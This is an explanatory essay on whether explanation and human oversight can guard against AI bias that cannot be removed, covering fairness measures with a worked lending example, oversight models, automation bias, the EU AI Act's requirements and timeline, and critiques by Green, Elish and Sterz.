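# Explainability and human oversight as safeguards against AI bias that cannot be removed: limits and evidence

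## Bias, explanation and human oversight: what the terms mean

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or benefits, and hospitals use them in diagnosis. These systems can treat one group worse than another or make more mistakes about it. Engineers can reduce such bias by correcting the data and the model, but they cannot count on removing all of it. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an AI system cannot have zero risk of bias. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025) agree in *AI bias*, a guide for lawyers, and attribute this to human fallibility.

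Many principles for responsible AI, and a number of laws, accept that some bias will remain and rely on two safeguards against it. One is explanation, an account of why the system produced its output. The other is human oversight, in which a person reviews the output and can accept, change or stop it. Schwartz and colleagues count a "human-in-the-loop" among the important practices against bias, but add that no practice, alone or combined with others, is a cure-all. Whether explanation and oversight can make up for the remaining bias depends partly on what people mean by "bias", "explanation" and "oversight", since each term covers several different things.

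### How a decision system learns from past records

Most of the systems at issue learn from examples. A lender that wants to predict default starts with the records of past borrowers. Each record holds inputs, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, and an outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid. A learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender then enters a new applicant's details and gets back a score that estimates the risk of default. Someone at the lender chooses a cut-off, and the system flags every applicant who scores above it. Nobody programs in the reasons people default, so the model contains whatever patterns in the old records went along with default, whether or not they are sensible.

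The records seldom measure exactly what decision-makers care about. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has a recommender that scores how well the text of each CV matches the text of a job advertisement and shows recruiters the highest-scoring candidates. The company trained it on the positive and negative replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). Jobindex does not know whether employers went on to hire them. The scores therefore reflect who is likely to reply positively to a recruiter, which is related to, but not the same as, who would do the job well.

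The gap can do more damage in policing. Software that predicts crime learns from arrest records, which show where the police made arrests, not where people committed crimes. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga point out that if officers arrested members of one group more readily, the software can overstate the risk that members of that group pose. They also describe a problem of missing data. Face recognition is less accurate for darker skin, and one likely reason is that the training data included too few darker faces. Systems that run on hand-written rules don't learn from training data, but they can still be biased because their developers choose which variables count and how much.

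Sex and race are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination. Deleting them from the records does not guarantee that bias is removed, because other inputs can carry information about them. A postcode may indicate race, and the name of a women's college on a CV reveals the applicant's sex. Such an input is called a proxy. If it helps to predict the recorded outcome, the learning procedure will give it weight.

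### Three meanings of bias

Poama and Fosch-Villaronga define bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Their definition explains why people arguing about bias so often misunderstand each other: they are applying different norms. Some philosophers disagree with this definition and treat biases as useful best guesses under uncertainty, which are not wrong in themselves.

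In statistics, the norm is accuracy, and bias is error that pushes results in one direction, unlike random error, which makes results imprecise but balances out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense. So is a credit model that overstates every borrower's risk by five percentage points, even though it overstates the risk of all groups equally.

A second norm is equality between groups. Under this norm, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or in the errors it makes about them. It can exist without any statistical error. A model may estimate two groups' default rates exactly and still lead the lender to refuse far more people in the poorer group. People disagree about whether that is unfair. The debate over explanation and oversight is mainly about bias as unequal outcomes, especially remaining bias, the bias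 left after reasonable efforts to correct the data and the model.

The law supplies a third norm. Schwartz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that US courts generally recognise two forms of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an individual less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a policy that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. For hiring, federal agencies use a rough test called the four-fifths rule. They generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Courts also ask whether the gap could be due to chance, and federal appeal courts disagree about whether the claimant must also show that it is large enough to matter in practice.

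So an unequal outcome can be evidence of unlawful discrimination without proving it. Discrimination can also occur when average outcomes are equal. Claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern "screen out", where a person loses a job opportunity because a disability made them do badly on an assessment. An employer's software could screen out such a person even if testing showed that disabled and non-disabled applicants score equally well on average.

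### Measuring unequal outcomes

Even setting the law aside, different measures of the difference between groups can give conflicting results for the same system. Suppose a lender's system scores 1,000 borrowers in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 500 people will default. The system flags 500, of whom 350 will default. In group B, 200 people will default. The system flags 200, of whom 140 will default.

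| | How to work it out | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and will default | count | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged, but will repay | count | 150 | 60 |
| Not flagged, but will default | count | 150 | 60 |
| Not flagged, and will repay | count | 350 | 740 |
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ all borrowers | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| Precision | flagged who default ÷ all flagged | 350 ÷ 500 = 70% | 140 ÷ 200 = 70% |
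| False negative rate | defaulters missed ÷ all defaulters | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |
| False positive rate | repayers flagged ÷ all repayers | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% |

The system is even-handed in its precision, since a flagged borrower in either group has a 70% chance of defaulting. It also misses the same share of defaulters in both groups. But among borrowers who would have repaid, it wrongly flags 30% in group A and 7.5% in group B, a fourfold difference. The lender has reason to look at precision because it wants its flags to be right. A reliable borrower in group A has strong reason to look at the false positive rate, which is the share of reliable borrowers who are wrongly flagged. Better engineering would not fully reconcile these measures, because no imperfect system can equalise precision, the share of defaulters missed and the false positive rate across two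 groups that default at different rates.

Demographic parity is a simpler standard that requires equal rates of favourable decisions, regardless of who repays. If the lender refuses everyone the system flags, it lends to 50% of group A and 80% of group B. Researchers often report the ratio of the two rates, which is 1 at parity and 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625 here. That is well under the four-fifths mark, though Kaya and Bogers treat the mark only as a rule of thumb because it comes from US practice and may not suit Europe. In their work on recruitment, they prefer conditional demographic parity, which compares men and women only among candidates qualified for the job.

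The names of the errors can confuse readers because they differ between papers. In the table, a "positive" is a predicted default, so a reliable borrower whom the system flags is a false positive. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) also use a loan example in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, but they call the same error, refusing a reliable borrower, a false negative.

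### Kinds of explanation

Researchers call an explanation local if it covers one decision, such as why the system flagged one borrower on one day, and global if it covers the whole model, such as a ranking of the inputs by their influence across all 2,000 borrowers. Schoeffer and colleagues note that, on some accounts, a large set of local explanations can add up to a picture of the whole model.

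The most common form of local explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a weight for its influence on the output. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate these weights without needing to know how the model works internally. For the flagged borrower, a short chart might show that high existing debt raised the risk score a lot, the postcode raised it slightly and a long time in the same job lowered it. For text such as a CV, the software usually highlights the words that influenced the output most.

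A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "the system would not have flagged this application if monthly repayments had been 300 euros lower." Written reasons explain the result in ordinary sentences, which a caseworker or software may write. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, asks for plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasoning behind each decision under review in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It also asks for confidence scores, which indicate how certain a prediction is but do not explain it.

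Any of these explanations may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what actually drove the output. An unfaithful explanation may still sound reasonable. This is a particular risk with written reasons, because fluent prose is easy to produce after the fact.

People also want explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find faults, such as a medical model relying on the marks of one hospital's scanner instead of signs of disease. A reviewer needs to know whether to follow a particular recommendation about a particular person. The person affected may want to contest the decision or learn what to change before applying again, and a regulator wants to know whether the system complies with the law. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that some of these aims may be impossible to meet together. The counterfactual about monthly repayments could be just what the borrower needs,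 but a regulator would learn nothing from it about the gap between 30% and 7.5%.

That example also shows the difference between fair procedures and fair outcomes, which Schoeffer and colleagues call procedural and distributive fairness. Feature attribution bears most directly on procedure, because it concerns which inputs the system used, while the measures in the table concern outcomes. A model can ignore every input that looks suspicious and still produce unequal error rates.

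### Kinds of oversight

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

Three arrangements for human oversight recur in the literature. A human is "in the loop" when, for example, a loan officer must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. A human is "on the loop" when the system issues decisions by itself while a supervisor watches and steps in if something looks wrong. In the third arrangement, a person or group, such as a committee, supervises the system as a whole by setting its purpose and limits, reviewing its results in bulk and deciding whether to keep using it. European Commission guidelines call this "human-in-command",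 and *Human Agency and Oversight*, which defines all three terms, includes in it the decision not to use an AI system at all. Others call it "over the loop". Kaya and Bogers, following an earlier scheme, instead list a human "out of the loop", where people take no part because they would react too slowly, as in collision detection. This means there is no human oversight during operation, which is different from supervising the system as a whole.

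*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in each arrangement. Having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and under a heavy caseload it becomes rubber-stamping. Monitoring decisions and intervening depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Supervising the system as a whole can handle large numbers of decisions but detects harm to individuals late. The paper proposes layering the arrangements according to the stakes and keeping case-by-case approval for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people.

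However, writers use the loop terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "in the loop" is applied both to someone who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose a test based on what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if no decision would be issued, and a switch if the decision would be issued but the person could have stopped or changed it. A loan officer who must sign every refusal for it to take effect is a gate, even if she signs casually. A manager who has an hour to veto a refusal before it goes out automatically is a switch.

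Baum and Laux then distinguish oversight by when it happens. A person may watch in real time and stop a decision before it takes effect. A person may review logs every week, which can improve only later decisions. Or a person may set limits in advance, such as barring the system from refusing applicants over a certain age without referral, and revise them based on results. The EDPS also recognises oversight before deployment, during operation and after the decision. It considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential because the operator can still prevent the harm. Outcome monitoring, a form of later review, means measuring final decisions by group over many cases to detect disparities.

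On Baum and Laux's account a gate is not yet an overseer. Oversight requires someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the process, and who is in a position to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. A person who clicks "approve" without exercising judgement fails that condition. The authors see the same difference in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and on its wording a perfunctory human presence might satisfy it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a harder standard, that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. (The Act, which legislators amended in 2026, applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.)

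The EDPS goes further and defines "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, an organisation that says its oversight is effective needs evidence that the decisions came out better, not just a job title or a button on a screen.

### How reviewers respond to advice

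Much of what a human reviewer contributes depends on three tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it agrees with one's beliefs or stereotypes.

The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that blind acceptance and rejection on principle can both make results worse than the system's own. But not all distrust is aversion in this sense, because a reviewer with evidence that a system performs badly is right to be sceptical, as Poama and Fosch-Villaronga note.

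The lender's figures show how selective adherence can increase bias. A loan officer who followed every flag would pass on the system's false positive rates unchanged, 30% in group A and 7.5% in group B. Suppose instead that the officer thinks of people in group B as reliable, accepts every flag in group A and overrides half of the flags in group B, choosing them no better than at random. Wrongful refusals in group B fall from 60 to 30, a rate of 3.75%, while the rate in group A stays at 30%. Reliable borrowers in group A are now eight times as likely to be wrongly refused as those in group B, up from four times under the system alone. The officer's file would still show 100 overrides.

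## The case for explanation and oversight as safeguards

A prejudiced reviewer can make a biased system worse. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) support human oversight in *Better together*, a legal study of oversight and fairness under the EU's AI Act, but acknowledge that reviewers may rely on a system too heavily or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They still think the extra safeguard seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. The case for this view starts from the bias that engineers cannot remove.

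### The argument from remaining risk

The first premise is that nobody can bring bias to zero. Schwartz and colleagues take this position, and so does the World Economic Forum's *We need to overcome AI's inherent human bias*, an opinion article that calls bias "unavoidable" because people build the systems. In the article's example, two common techniques, logistic regression and a neural net, both predict employee resignations with 94% accuracy from a dataset of 15,000 observations. The regression points a manager towards workloads and work accidents and gives salary little weight, while the neural net makes salary a leading factor. The example shows that accuracy tests can leave a developer to choose between equally accurate models with different implications, though it concerns keeping staff rather than gaps between groups.

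Refusing to use AI would not get rid of bias either, because the people who would decide on loans instead are also biased. NIST's *AI Research*, a web page from the US standards institute that published Schwartz and colleagues' report, describes bias as "neither new nor unique to AI". When it announced the report, NIST said that much of the bias in AI systems comes from human and institutional biases. The fair comparison is therefore with the decisions people would make without the system, not with perfect decisions. AI still calls for special care because it can increase the speed and scale of harmful biases. A faulty lending model affects applicants at every branch that uses it, rather than only those who see one prejudiced loan officer.

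The case for these safeguards is that if some bias will remain and the decisions will go ahead anyway, organisations must make the remaining risk visible and give someone the power to correct it. Explanation is supposed to provide the visibility, and oversight the correction. They depend on each other, because an officer who sees that a postcode raised a risk score can't correct the mistake without the power to change the result, and an officer with that power who knows nothing about what produced the score has little idea which scores to doubt. The World Economic Forum article also links the two in its call for industry to set requirements for explainable AI, so that engineers will value the decision-maker and the algorithm as one system.

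The argument for oversight is most convincing when oversight comes after other safeguards. The German technical association VDE describes a safety standard, EN 18228, that puts safe design first, protective measures second, and user information and training third. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, the provider cannot put the system on the market. Under this approach, a lender cannot excuse a badly biased model on the grounds that an officer signs the refusals.

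The steps so far show only that organisations must do something about the remaining bias, and they could instead change the cut-off, measure final decisions by group or abandon the system. The case for explanation and oversight also needs the premise that reviewers will catch enough of the errors, and in the right places. In the lender example, the system wrongly flags 150 of the 500 reliable borrowers in group A and 60 of the 800 in group B. If the lender's officers spot 40% of these mistakes in each group, they clear 60 people in group A and 24 in group B, and the false positive rates fall to 18% and 4.5%. This benefits 84 people, but a reliable borrower in group A is still four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. To close the gap while catching 40% of the mistakes in group B, the officers would have to catch 85% of those in group A.

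### Which reasons depend on results

Supporters have several reasons for expecting explanation and oversight to help, and some of them would survive evidence that decisions had not improved.

One reason for human oversight is that a reviewer may know facts the model lacks. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher whose student keeps doing badly in exams. The teacher talks to the student instead of assuming laziness, and learns of a learning disability, or of younger siblings who need care. The teacher can then extend deadlines or change the form of assessment, whereas a rigid standard would penalise the student for these circumstances. They call this empathy and regard it as a route to fairer decisions. They also describe airline passenger screening, where software produces only probabilities and police officers review its analysis before deciding whether to investigate someone further. Whether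 such review helps is an empirical question, and depends on whether reviewers have the extra facts, or the time to ask for them, and weigh them well. A loan officer who sees only the data the model has already used cannot help in this way.

Explanations may also expose improper grounds for a decision. As part of its case for the AI Act, the European Commission argues that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring or in a claim for benefits. If an explanation highlighted the name of a women's college as a reason for rejecting a CV, a recruiter would have grounds to step in. This is also an empirical claim, since the safeguard works only if the explanation is faithful and the recruiter recognises the college as a proxy and acts on it.

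Accountability is another reason for human oversight. An AI system has no legal personality, so no court can hold it liable. Corrêa and colleagues say that liability serves to compensate victims and deter bad conduct, and that both require a person. In their medical example, a trained professional reviews and confirms the system's diagnosis and so answers for it. A patient may value that even if the review does not reduce the number of wrong diagnoses. The claim that liability deters bad conduct, however, is a prediction about how doctors will behave, and it needs evidence. The whole argument also depends on the doctor having been able to decide otherwise, because a doctor with neither the time nor the authority to disagree would only be taking the blame for the system's diagnosis.

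Finally, institutions may owe reasons and a hearing to the people they decide about. Someone who loses a benefit has a claim to know why and to reply, even if the agency would reach the same decision again. This claim also supports individual rights to an explanation. Corrêa and colleagues report that the EU's Court of Justice has linked meaningful human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions, in cases on air passenger records and on the German credit agency Schufa. People can be owed a hearing even if hearings don't reduce errors, but the reasons they are given must be true and their reply must be able to affect the outcome.

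Accountability and the right to a hearing would be reasons to keep human reviewers even if experiments showed that they never reduced bias, but neither would be a reason to think that the remaining bias was under control. For example, a lender accused of wrongly refusing applicants in group A does not address that complaint by saying that every applicant may speak to an officer.

### Principles and guidance

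The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It includes "capacity for human agency and oversight" among the safeguards for human rights and fairness. It also calls for plain information, "where feasible and useful", about the data, factors or logic behind an output, so that the people affected can understand it. People harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The Recommendation does not bind governments or companies, and its qualifiers leave them a lot of discretion.

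Also in 2019, a European Commission expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the guidelines connect oversight with human autonomy. The AI Act does not explicitly give that purpose and says instead that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The purpose affects how to judge the evidence, because oversight that catches none of a system's errors might still protect autonomy, but it has failed if it was meant to reduce risk and the risk stays the same.

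The NIST report on AI bias makes a more guarded case, presenting human involvement as only one of several practices. NIST advises developers to look for sources of bias beyond data and machine learning, in the social factors that influence how people develop technology. These factors are also a problem for oversight, since reviewers work in the same institutions as developers and may share their biases.

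As of 2022, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required that in high-impact cases at federal agencies "the final decision must be made by a human". The law professor Talia Gillis quotes this rule in *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute. She also cites a Washington State facial recognition law that requires "meaningful human review" by someone with authority to alter the decision.

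Gillis points out that these laws require a person to make the decision but test the algorithm as if it decided alone. The Canadian directive, for example, required agencies to assess the algorithm's impact and test its outputs for bias. Gillis, Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin built a formal model of decisions that people make with algorithmic advice. In it, when the person deciding is biased, removing protected attributes from the algorithm can fail to reduce the disparity in final decisions, or even increase it. Gillis therefore wants regulators to assess and monitor the person and the algorithm together. She leaves open whether requiring a human decision-maker achieves its purpose.

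### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act contains the most detailed version of the argument. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it. The Act classes credit-scoring and CV-sorting software as high-risk, so if a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, both have duties.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to stating the argument from remaining risk. The software company must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then, where appropriate, adopt measures to control "risks that cannot be eliminated". The remaining risk must be acceptable, but Article 9 gives no figure for the largest acceptable gap in error rates. The legal paper *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable risk through proportionality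 and the safety principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

Article 10 requires the company to examine its datasets for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against those it finds. The company must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. One of the Act's introductory recitals says that biases can be inherent in datasets, especially historical ones. The article gives special attention to outputs that influence later inputs. For instance, a bank that refuses most applicants from one district will have few repayment records from there when it next trains the model.

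Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could put fundamental rights at risk. "Where applicable", they must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. "When appropriate", they must also report how well it performs for specific groups, which could alert the bank to the gap in false positive rates between groups A and B. But both of these requirements are qualified, and Article 13 does not expressly require every high-risk system to explain each output.

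Article 14 requires effective oversight, especially of risks that "persist despite" the Act's other requirements. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the company must enable the bank's officer to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also enable the officer to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

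So the legislators knew about one of the main weaknesses of oversight, and they responded by making the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the problem. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank using the software decides how many files an officer must get through in an hour. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 does not require a second reviewer for credit or hiring.

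Under Article 26, the bank itself must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

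Together, these articles offer a reviewer serious support, but none expressly requires the bank to show that its officers' decisions are fairer than the system's scores. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly delivers the promised fairness, and criticise its lack of rules on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. Ben Green, whom they cite, doubts that law can secure meaningful oversight at all.

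### Where the high-risk duties stand in December 2026

None of the duties described in Articles 9, 10, 13, 14 and 26 applies yet. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The legislators cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same new starting dates.

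| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the relevant date above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems that were on the market before the relevant date above | Only after a significant change in design |

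The exemption in the last row could matter a great deal because it covers a type and model of system, not just the individual copies already sold. If the software company lawfully sells its credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others after the deadline. A bank that buys it in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer, although data protection law would still apply. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives different cut-off dates for older systems, but only the amended law is binding.

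The Omnibus also made it easier to look for bias. Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently usually requires data on who belongs to which group, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deployers, and providers of other AI systems, may do the same under similar conditions, but the article does not require them to check for bias. This permission already applies, unlike the high-risk duties.

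Legislators, however, weakened the Act's AI literacy requirement, which Corrêa and colleagues had counted among its remedies for reviewers who know too little. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained, but it will not apply before December 2027.

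## The case against relying on them without proof

The AI Act's oversight duties are based on the assumption that a competent person with authority over a system will catch errors that its designers missed. Some critics argue that laws built on this assumption do harm. Others think oversight can work, but only under conditions that an organisation must show it has met. People often confuse the two views. For example, Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, counts Ben Green among the researchers who would abandon oversight altogether, but Green writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight".

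### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills. Another ten concern controversial risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare, so the collection is not a representative sample. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular prediction, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. The term excludes committees that govern a system as a whole.

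| What the policies do | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | A token human step is enough to escape the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Documents on Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool | People are poor judges of which recommendations to reject |
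| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | None defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many of the most disputed systems, because in courts and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision already. Many of these laws let people ask for human review afterwards. Green objects that people must know about this right to use it, and that the review comes after the harm has happened.

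Some policies rely on staff discretion to prevent harm. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, wrote that their screening tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own judgement. Green disputes this reasoning, citing experiments and field studies in which people followed bad advice, rejected good advice or added racial bias of their own. He acknowledges that one evaluation found Allegheny staff overriding many of the tool's errors, but says that the vast majority of the research supports the opposite conclusion.

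Policies that call for "meaningful" input usually require reviewers to have the authority to disagree with the system, to understand it, and to weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Green points out that judges already have this authority and often use it badly. He cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and others in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. He concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, which is the first flaw he identifies in them.

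### How an ineffective safeguard could do harm

The second flaw Green identifies in oversight requirements is that they make faulty tools acceptable and shift the blame for them. His main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about the tool's errors and biases, but it relied on judges' discretion and required a written list of those concerns to accompany the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

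Green finds this reasoning circular. The scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough, and whether an algorithm should influence sentences at all.

Green makes a similar argument about overrides. European and British data protection guidance warns that if reviewers agree with a system too often, regulators should treat its decisions as solely automated. But Green says that if a tool needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The EDPS's 2026 checklist similarly advises EU institutions not to put a system into production while it needs frequent intervention to avoid harm. The number of overrides is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on both the quality of the system and the attentiveness of its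 reviewers. A lender whose officers rarely override, for example, could have a good system or inattentive officers.

Green describes the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

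*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a critical water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring faults and cut corners on valve tests. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public account focused on them and left out the designers, managers and regulators.

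Elish's cases are industrial and transport accidents, and she says that not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. One exception was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The harm became apparent slowly, the technicians could not see the fault, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident. Her account therefore fits the Detroit arrest better than it fits a lender whose unequal error rates emerge over several years, where there may be no single officer to blame.

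Green shows that officials and companies used human oversight to defend questionable tools. He does not compare agencies with and without an oversight requirement, so it remains unclear how often the requirement led an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Part of his argument applies even when reviewers perform well. If a surveillance tool violates people's rights even when it is accurate, a skilled reviewer who removes its errors only makes the tool harder to oppose.

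### Green's alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which begins by requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency must consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision that needs a lot of discretion should stay entirely with people if the algorithm is untrustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm can largely take over a decision that needs little discretion, where too much human involvement could make the results worse. In cases between these extremes, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

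An agency that plans to rely on human oversight must also show that it works. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then running experiments with the staff who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency should keep monitoring, for instance by checking for racial disparities in how staff override the tool. If there isn't enough evidence that oversight works, the agency should assume that it doesn't.

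In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report before the tool is used. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want. The city council then accepts or rejects it after a public meeting. National agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them.

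This proposal is for governments, and a private lender has no electorate to consult. Public approval also doesn't guarantee fairness, since a majority may be content with a tool whose errors fall mainly on a minority. The demand for evidence is easier to apply to private companies. A financial regulator could ask a bank for the same experiments before letting it count its officers as a safeguard.

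### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this if, and only if, four conditions hold:

- Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A loan officer whose objections go into a file that nobody acts on lacks it.
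- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it. The person need not understand everything about the system.
- Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine it, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to reject well-ranked applicants of colour.

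On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. An operator in one of Elish's crumple zones, who lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent the failure, was therefore neither fully responsible for it nor an effective overseer. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers notice when they lack such power or knowledge. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

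The conditions also help identify badly designed jobs. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings has conflicting duties if fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Requiring reviewers to explain each override may make them more careful, but it may also discourage overrides that are hard to justify in writing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating.

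Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the AI Act and found that Articles 14 and 26 cover the first three fairly well but contain little about fitting intentions. They also noted that Article 14 calls for overseers who can interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. For example, a loan officer may understand what a risk score means without knowing that the "years in current job" field counts parental leave as a break.

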